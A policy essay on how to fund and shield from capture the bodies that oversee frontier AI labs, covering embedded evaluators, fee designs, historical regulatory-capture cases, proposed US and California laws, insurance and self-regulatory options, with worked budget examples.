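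None of these methods makes funding grow automatically. Suppose every lab's revenue doubles. If the regulator may hire according to the square-root rule, the teams grow to 40, 33 and 12, and the staff bills rise from $60 million to $85 million. If the legislature has fixed the staff at 60, the bills stay at $60 million, and each overseer has 41% more work. If pay then rises by half, the hourly rate rises with it and the labs owe $90 million, but they still have only 60 people checking them.

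The nuclear commission is in roughly this position. Its fees cover nearly all of its budget, but Congress still votes on that budget every year. A rising spending limit for an AI regulator, like the one suggested for an assessment, would avoid this only if the regulator could also use the money to add staff.

Under hourly billing, the regulator also collects nothing for a vacant post. If a fifth of the 60 posts are vacant, it collects $48 million instead of $60 million, just when it needs money for recruitment. A flat fee based on planned posts, with a correction the next year, would fix this.

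Hiring ahead of growth is also risky. Around 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had grown to about 4,000 people, partly to review a wave of proposed reactors, most of which were never built. Owners of existing plants complained about paying for an agency that had become too big, and in January 2019 a new law capped the annual fee for operating reactors at its 2015 level plus inflation. An AI regulator that hires for the labs' future growth should expect the same complaint if that growth stops.

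### What the labs have agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require other labs to match it. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab did what it claimed.

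Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access that day. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX AI signed it alongside President Trump (Sanger, 2026). The one-page agreement requires each company to monitor its models, maintain an internal team that checks the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The law firm thinks the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

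Sanger describes the outside experts as embedded in the companies, with the power to blow the whistle. Other accounts of the Accord mention only an external auditor or evaluator, who would not have to work inside the lab. The signatories have no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

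Before these promises, METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each had one researcher inside OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives their terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a much broader agreement between Anthropic and METR, announced on 15 October. In November OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions.

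| Evaluator and lab | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three weeks, one researcher each | Internal code, documents and some staff; researchers accompanied, on OpenAI devices that stayed on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the researchers couldn't disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
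| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and safety documents | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information | OpenAI's agreement sets limits |

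Anthropic's terms are close to what Amodei promised. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators would publish without the company's editorial control, which is true apart from the redactions. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open while negotiating the terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

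OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but feared that the company was retreating to the weaker commitments in the Accord. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The arrangements are pilots, and Transluce expects a second, deeper assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still move closer to what Altman described.

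The labs choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

However, the labs mostly don't pay the evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. Donors therefore pay most of the salaries. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six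 months. That would pay the 60 overseers in the worked example for about 14 months, but METR also has many other projects to fund.

This keeps the labs from controlling the evaluators' income, but it also means that the number of evaluators doesn't automatically grow with the lab. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of paperwork, and that the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. The square-root rule would assign eight people to even the smallest hypothetical lab.

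### Officials or private evaluators

Leicht wants private evaluators to do this work instead of officials. He argues that the US government lacks the expertise, and that the federal center for testing AI is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department. Several parts of the administration are competing to control AI policy, so expertise built in one could be wasted if another wins. Private evaluators could work for whichever agency won. They also know the labs' staff and culture, whereas he expects employees would stop talking if government security experts joined their chat channel.

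Leicht also objects to having officials inside private companies at all. The Chinese Communist Party places its people in firms across much of the economy, and he thinks Americans are right to dislike that. A private evaluator adds a layer of separation between the government and the company. Evaluators would watch the lab and investigate incidents, but the government would have to make a separate decision before taking any further action.

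The argument from expertise is strong for now. Recruiting an official team would take a year or more, while METR already has people at Anthropic. But the argument depends partly on money, since an agency that could bill the labs and pay well might hire some of the same people. Leicht also admits that the private groups aren't ready for the whole job. He considers METR the closest to a complete evaluator, with Apollo getting there and most others much narrower.

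The comparison with China is less convincing. Federal inspectors have worked in American slaughterhouses since 1906, and few people see the resident inspectors at nuclear plants as political agents. In both cases a statute limits what the inspectors can check. Leicht's short-term plan has weaker limits, because it relies on White House officials phoning the labs with requests that the labs are afraid to refuse. He calls this objectionable and would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. A company can challenge a formal order in court more easily than a phone call.

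There is still a real danger that an administration would use officials inside a lab to punish a company it dislikes or to influence its models' output. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts giving supervisors discretion only where the goal is important enough to outweigh the risk. Wills would also limit supervisors to the most serious risks. A law could also require a public record of the number and type of the regulator's requests, and provide a quick appeal to a judge.

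The two approaches can also work together. A public regulator could hold the legal powers, choose private evaluators, pay them under contract and bill the labs for the cost. The labs would then pay for the work without choosing who did it, and the evaluators wouldn't depend on donors. Leicht's plan could develop this way, since he suggests government contracts or a self-regulatory organisation that picks the evaluators. Contracts paid from ordinary appropriations would grow no faster than other public budgets, whereas an organisation funded by dues could grow with the industry. Whichever body pays would also have to guard against capture, which Leicht calls an open problem.

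### Secrets, clearances and hiring

The labs worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival. Some of what a lab considers crucial intellectual property also helps to show how risky a model is, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this leads to disputes and redactions. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, for example. Under a private agreement, the lab mostly decides what counts as a secret. A law could give officials access to everything relevant and restrict only what they publish.

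A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets commits a crime and loses the job, whereas private evaluators are bound mostly by contracts. Either kind of team would attract hackers, a danger Wills raises about supervisors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working only on the lab's devices and premises, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI, reduces the risk but gives the lab control of the machines its overseers use.

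Some team members would also need security clearances. An evaluator may have to compare a model's instructions with classified information to judge whether they would help someone build a weapon. Clearances often take months, and US agencies normally give them only to citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. A regulator could clear a small group for weapons testing and keep everyone else on unclassified work. It would have to start the clearance process well before a lab's growth made it necessary.

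Pay may be the hardest problem. The ordinary US civil-service scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, a fifth of the salary in the worked example. Billing the labs doesn't let a regulator pay more unless the law also lets it set its own salaries, as Congress has done for the bank regulators. Wills thinks governments can attract some people with the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. Leicht similarly says private evaluators would find recruiting easier if researchers believed they could have as much influence outside a lab as on its safety team. An official who could delay a release would have more influence than most people on that team, which might persuade some safety researchers to accept less money.

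## Keeping the labs from influencing the regulators they pay for

A lab that pays for its own oversight can influence the overseers in three ways. It can threaten their income, it can pick overseers likely to go easy on it, and its staff can win them over by working beside them every day. A safeguard against one often does nothing about the others. For example, moving officials from lab to lab won't help an agency that can't afford to lose its biggest payer.

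### Depending on one company's fees

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks until 2011, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual paid the most, providing 12% to 15% of the office's income between 2003 and 2008. A Senate investigation found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious problems at the bank over about five years, but the office took little formal action and kept rating the bank as sound until 2008. The office's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

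Banks could also choose their regulator. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, switched from other federal supervisors to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Each such switch moved fees from one agency to another, so every agency had a reason to accommodate banks.

The office might have been just as lenient without the fees, because many officials at the time believed that banks could manage their own risks. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tried to separate the effect of a bank's fee from the effect of its size, using the points in fee schedules where the charge on each extra dollar of assets changes. They found that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid more, and that those banks took on more debt and riskier assets. Their model predicts that the problem gets worse when a regulator is short of money.

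A regulator of frontier labs would depend on its payers much more than the thrift office did. In the example with three invented labs, the largest would supply 57% of the $105 million budget if the regulator billed by revenue, and 48% if it billed by the work each lab causes. Most agencies would find it hard to fine a company that provides about half their budget.

A regulator can be influenced if it loses money by upsetting a company, so the best protection is to make sure that upsetting a company doesn't shrink its budget. A cost-recovery assessment does this better than a fee for each service, because the regulator sets its total first, and if one lab leaves, the others make up the difference. The law can also put all the labs under one regulator and charge any company that sells in the country, wherever it is based. If Kisin and Manela's model is right, a cash reserve would help too,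 since an agency with a year's money saved has less reason to please anyone.

### What drug companies bought with their fees

Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992, and they now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug that needed clinical data. The fees solved a shortage of reviewers that, before 1992, had kept patients waiting years for drugs already on sale in Europe. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months to 14 since 1993.

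The drug industry's influence comes from negotiating the terms of the fees. No single company dominates the payments, and a company owes the same fee whether or not the agency approves its drug. But the law expires every five years, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate with the drug companies' trade associations over what the agency will do with the money. The agency has mainly promised speed, such as finishing 90% of standard reviews within ten months. For the first ten years, the law also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after they went on sale. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues showed in 2022 that the negotiations had come to cover much more than review times, including the kinds of evidence the agency would accept.

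Economists and political scientists disagree about whether faster drug approval caused deaths. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs during the first decade of fees had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. The GAO found that companies withdrew just over 3% of new drugs for safety reasons before the fees and about 3.5% afterwards.

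A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA reviewers approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a review deadline, and that these drugs had more problems later. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were about 5.5 times those of other drugs, though this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few withdrawals. FDA staff disputed the data. A larger analysis by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

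A faster agency can save lives overall while making worse decisions in the last weeks before a deadline, so both sides could be right. For AI, the deadlines matter more than the fees. A law can make labs pay without letting them negotiate how quickly the regulator must finish or what it may examine. It can also let the regulator pause the deadline when a lab sends evidence late.

### Letting the company choose who checks it

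The best evidence on letting companies choose their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant hired and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

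The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Technical staff made unannounced visits to repeat a sample of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

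Under the old rules, when plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The true share was 59%, and many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported honestly for the pool but leniently for the plants that hired them, so the false reports came from the hiring arrangement and not a lack of skill. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

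The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so it is hard to tell how much the lottery, the pooled pay and the repeat visits each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a lab's safety case is sound. A repeat measurement can show that an auditor lied, but a second review of a safety case may not, because honest experts can disagree about a model.

Investors used to pay credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that the gap closed once both did. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank with mortgage bonds to sell could take its business to whichever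 agency promised the better grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

Congress almost adopted the Gujarat remedy for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's proposal to have a public board assign a rating agency to each new complex security. The final law replaced the proposal with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never set up the board. A designer who wants assignment by lot should therefore put it in the statute rather than leave it for a regulator to consider.

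Boeing had influence over the checks on its aircraft because it chose the people who did them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint some of their own employees to approve designs on its behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. In a company survey that month, 39% of the Boeing employees doing this work said they had felt undue pressure. Two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that regulators had not fully understood pushed the planes' noses down. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each appointee.

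### Working side by side

Overseers can lose their independence through daily contact with a company, even if it neither pays nor picks them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which doesn't depend on bank fees, asked David Beim of Columbia University why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim described officials who deferred to the banks and watered down their findings to avoid conflict. One official told him that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job.

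The GAO examined the risk of regulatory capture at the Federal Reserve in a 2017 report and at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in a 2019 report. Both agencies had policies against capture, such as moving senior examiners to a different bank after several years, but the GAO found that they applied these policies unevenly. At the Comptroller's office, it found gaps in examiners' records of their dealings with banks and their reasons for decisions. Without those records, a reviewer can't tell whether an examiner dropped a criticism because of new evidence or because of the bank's influence.

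Rotating overseers probably helps. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had inspected before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. But each newcomer has to learn the company. If the 60 overseers in the worked example each spend five years at a lab, 12 of them move every year. If each takes six months to become useful, the regulator loses six person-years of work annually, a tenth of its capacity. With three-year terms, it would lose a sixth. The actual loss may be smaller, because labs change so quickly that even officials who stay have to keep relearning.

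Moving the whole team out of the building is riskier. Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Manela studied banks whose national supervisor had closed its nearest field office. Compared with similar banks in the same area, these banks paid out more cash, took on more debt and became more likely to fail. Supervisors close to a bank seem to notice useful things that distant ones miss. A sensible compromise is to give officials desks at the lab and a main office elsewhere, where they write their reports and colleagues assigned to rival labs can question them.

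A cooling-off period stops officials from taking a job with a company they have recently overseen. Since 2005, US law has made senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. There isn't much evidence on whether such bans work, but there is evidence of the problem they address. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents were of lower quality. With three labs, a ban covering only the lab an official oversaw would leave the other two free to hire them, and those labs may also value a reputation for leniency. A ban covering all three would put off many recruits unless the regulator paid them while they waited. If nine of the 60 overseers left each year, paying each of them for a year would cost $9 million.

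A second examiner may be the most useful protection against a lab's influence. In many American states, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared the two and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. It found no sign that state officials were trying to get jobs at the banks, and attributed more of the gap to their concern for the local economy and their more limited resources. Nobody would have noticed the gap if one agency had done all the examinations. An AI regulator could have a separate team repeat a tenth of each year's checks, which would take about six of its 60 people.

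### Verifiers that the labs hire

The main bill before Congress would let the labs choose who checks them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check a lab's safety practices. It would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

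The section on IVOs requires a lab to "retain" a licensed organisation. It doesn't assign one, limit how long the two may work together, or stop a lab from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. It also doesn't specify who pays, although a company that hires a firm normally pays it. The bill does address payment for a separate yearly audit of whether a lab follows its own published safety rules. The lab may pay that auditor but may not tie the payment to the result.

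A ban on making auditors' fees depend on their results is too weak on its own, because an auditor hoping for another contract next year has a reason to please the client even if this year's fee is fixed. Besides stopping bribes, as the ban does, the Gujarat trial removed auditors' hope of being rehired.

The bill has other safeguards that would do more:

- An IVO must send each report to the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security at the same moment as to the lab, so the lab can't negotiate the wording first.
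- The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the repeat visits in Gujarat.
- An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.
- The GAO would report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the industry.

How well these safeguards work depends on whether the Under Secretary has staff to carry them out. The bill lets the department charge large labs only for the cost of keeping a register of them. Licensing the IVOs and repeating their work would need ordinary appropriations, which have left the US center for AI testing with about $10 million a year. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over AI catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations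 to apply, but it would remove one of the IVOs' reasons to be careful.

The bill could also cut off a working source of money. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would bar states from setting their own new rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting at frontier labs, and New York's RAISE Act is one of the laws this clause targets. If courts read the clause broadly, New York might lose the power to bill labs for its oversight, and no federal assessment would replace that money.

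In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed something closer to the Gujarat arrangement. It warned against "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned" to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and requiring cooling-off periods for their staff. Anthropic presents these measures as options, but firmly recommends requiring developers to hire an evaluator.

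The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn seems to keep the duty but drop at least some of the options. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account, in which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and labs may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. The FRONTIER Act's audit has the same weak protection. An expert at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

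Assigning evaluators to labs by lot would be harder than assigning auditors to factories. Gujarat had plenty of qualified auditors, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them specialise in one kind of danger, such as biological weapons. With three labs and three evaluators, each lab would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same evaluator as last time. The draw would still stop a lab from dismissing an evaluator for being strict. A regulator could start by drawing lots only for the repeat checks, which need fewer people and less knowledge of the lab's history.

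### What became of California's bill

SB 813 is the first law of this kind in California, where most frontier labs are based. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it is now chapter 179 of that year's statutes, as the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* incorrectly describes it as having failed.

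The enacted SB 813 is very different from the bill that became well known. The April 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI models that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law does neither. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the matter.

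The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. No company has to use one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates" if the payment doesn't depend on the result. A lab can therefore choose its IVO, pay it and stop using it at any time. The law may help build a profession of AI auditors, but it does little to protect them from pressure by the labs that pay them.

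### Making insurers do the checking

The Institute for Law & AI objects to IVO proposals in general because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes that governments make developers buy liability insurance instead. A lab would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that misjudged the lab would lose its own money. This would give insurers a strong reason to assess labs accurately, even when a lab is shopping around for a lenient insurer.

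An insurer may have a stronger incentive to improve safety than the company it covers. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI uses the example of fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while a company that insures most of the street benefits from every house that doesn't burn. Nuclear power has worked somewhat like this for decades. US reactor owners must carry private liability cover, and their insurers inspect the plants and adjust the premiums. If damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds that cover, all the owners must contribute.

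Insurers don't know how to price AI disasters. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk, and that independent verification would have to come first. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more pessimistic, noting that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed the checks that would have let insurers make their customers safer. But CSIS is mostly discussing companies that use AI, and an insurer covering only three or four labs could demand much better access.

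A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer can pay. Suppose a lab has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so it would spend at most a tenth as much on prevention as society should want. Insurance therefore works best for serious accidents that insurers can still cover. It would add inspectors at the labs' expense without new legislation, but insurers would decide how many based on their own expected losses rather than the public's.

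### An industry-funded regulator

Several powerful people favour a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) like the one Thomas proposes, modelled on the stockbrokers' Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Google proposed one in June 2026, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published his own version on 14 July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, lists Senator Dave McCormick and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, among the idea's supporters.

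Under Hassabis's plan, labs would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations). Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to sell in the United States. Similar deadlines caused trouble in drug reviews, and it would be safer if reviewers could extend the thirty-day limit.

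The plan has made little visible progress in government. In July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version, which Bessent had helped develop, under which the body would report to the SEC. In early September the administration was still only considering the idea, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The White House Accord, signed later that month, does not set up such a body. Thomas suggests that the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs that antitrust law wouldn't forbid. Binding rules and compulsory membership would still need legislation.

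Thomas wants to prevent capture by giving independent governors a majority on the AI regulator's board, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The labs would elect their representatives together instead of getting one seat each. A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most existing independent ones. He also expects labs to want strict checks on their rivals.

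A public majority doesn't guarantee a tough regulator, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members' own interests can shift over time. FINRA's recent record somewhat supports that worry. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reports that an investor advocate at a March hearing called FINRA's rule rewrite a "path towards securities industry appeasement". FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* (2026) reports that FINRA now examines some firms every six years instead of every four. These changes may be sensible, since the current administration also wants lighter financial rules, but an AI oversight body that examined a lab every six years would be useless.

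FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, most of them small, and their interests often conflict. An AI version would start with perhaps five or six members, all facing the same costs from strict rules, and so few rivals can easily come to agree. Thomas's charge on computing providers wouldn't fully remove the labs' leverage either. Google is both a lab and one of the largest providers, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI.

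In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they can't replace public oversight. The history of stockbroking supports that. According to the Cato Institute, brokers' self-regulation left enough gaps that Congress expanded the SEC's powers over it in 1975. Thomas partly agrees with Steele. Under his proposal, the supervising agency could write a rule if the SRO failed to, and could enforce the rules directly.

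Nguyen and colleagues would divide oversight work according to who can safely pay for each part. Only neutral, non-industry money should fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Industry money could pay for shared testing tools, and bodies with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues would also put multiyear funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either.

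This division is cheap for taxpayers. If writing standards took a tenth of the $105 million budget, the public would pay $10.5 million a year, about what the US center gets now. The labs would pay for the other nine-tenths, the part that grows as they do. The division is imperfect because whoever builds a test influences what it can detect, so the standards body should be able to reject an industry tool.

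The table compares the proposals by who would choose the checker, who would pay, and what a lab could do about a checker it found too strict.

| Proposal | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What a displeased lab could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The lab, from a licensed list | Not stated, presumably the lab | Hire a different IVO |
| Anthropic's framework, with its optional safeguards | A government lottery, at least in high-stakes cases | A common industry fund | Ask the agency to lower the evaluator's rating |
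| California's SB 813 | The lab, if it wants an audit | The lab | Hire someone else, or stop |
| Compulsory insurance | The lab picks the insurer, which does the checking | The lab, through premiums | Find an insurer willing to take the risk |
| FINRA-style body | Nobody, since one body checks every lab | The industry | Lobby its board or the agency above it |

### Tax-funded regulators are captured too

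Supporters of industry funding can fairly reply that public money hasn't kept regulators independent. The FAA gets most of its budget from taxes on air travel and from the treasury, and it still let Boeing check most of its own work. The New York Fed's supervisors deferred to banks that weren't paying them. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations has to please the legislators who vote on them, and companies can influence legislators with campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

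A lab could also influence a federal regulator indirectly, by staying on good terms with the White House. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal agency will follow the party in power. The president wouldn't control the board of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which Thomas considers the main advantage of an SRO over a government agency. He also argues that SROs can pay market rates, whereas Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Lower pay gives officials more reason to think about their next job.

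Changing the source of the money isn't enough to prevent influence, but the source can still matter. Kisin and Manela compared banks under the same kinds of supervisor and found that higher fees went with more lenient supervision. In Gujarat, the same auditors changed their reports when the payer changed. Tax funding removes the threat to withhold fees, but a company may still choose its checkers or befriend them. A tax-funded agency therefore needs to rotate checkers, repeat checks and control who does them just as much as an agency that bills the labs.

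Most of these protections are cheap. Drawing lots costs almost nothing, and a second team repeating a tenth of the checks would cost the hypothetical regulator about $6 million a year in staff. The protections mainly require the labs to give up choosing their own evaluators.

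## How each option copes with growth, a slump and a dispute

An oversight body with rules against influence can still run out of money. The four main ways to fund one fall short in different circumstances, which this section illustrates with the three invented labs. The labs have revenue of $60 billion, $40 billion and $5 billion, and the body that oversees them needs $105 million a year.

The general tax and the levy both take 0.1% of the labs' revenue, but only the levy goes straight to the oversight body. The cost-recovery assessment splits the body's $105 million budget among the labs in proportion to revenue. Under the embedded-staff option, each lab pays for its own team plus a revenue-based share of the other costs, so the three labs' bills are $55 million, $40 million and $10 million.

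In the growth test, every lab's revenue doubles, and the square-root rule raises the body's need to about $149 million. In the slump test, every lab's revenue falls by 40%, but the body still needs $105 million. In the dispute test, the $40 billion lab stops paying for a year. The table shows how much the body could spend if nobody made a new decision, meaning that legislators repeat last year's vote and the body keeps its old budget and its limit of 60 staff.

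| Design | Growth (needs $149 million) | Slump (needs $105 million) | Dispute (needs $105 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tax, yearly appropriation | $105 million, $44 million short | $105 million, no gap | $105 million, no gap |
| Levy of 0.1% of revenue | $210 million, $61 million over | $63 million, $42 million short | $65 million, $40 million short |
| Assessment split by revenue | $105 million, $44 million short | $105 million, no gap | $65 million, $40 million short until the next bills |
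| Embedded staff billed to each lab | $105 million, $44 million short | $105 million, no gap | $65 million, $40 million short, mostly at one lab |

### When revenue doubles

Three designs leave the same $44 million gap. The head of the oversight body can close it under the assessment, but only legislators can close it under the general tax, even though the treasury has just collected an extra $105 million from the labs. Embedded staff would leave no gap if the law set the size of each team by formula.

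The levy's $61 million surplus is mostly waste if pay stays the same. If pay also rises by half, most of the surplus disappears, but the other designs fall $86 million short. A government that expects the labs to keep bidding up salaries therefore has more reason to choose the levy.

### When revenue falls

The square-root rule would cut the body's need to $81 million after a 40% fall in revenue, but its work probably wouldn't shrink that quickly. People would still be using the models the labs had already released. A lab short of cash might also cut its own safety team or rush out a product, which would give overseers more to do, so the test holds the need at $105 million.

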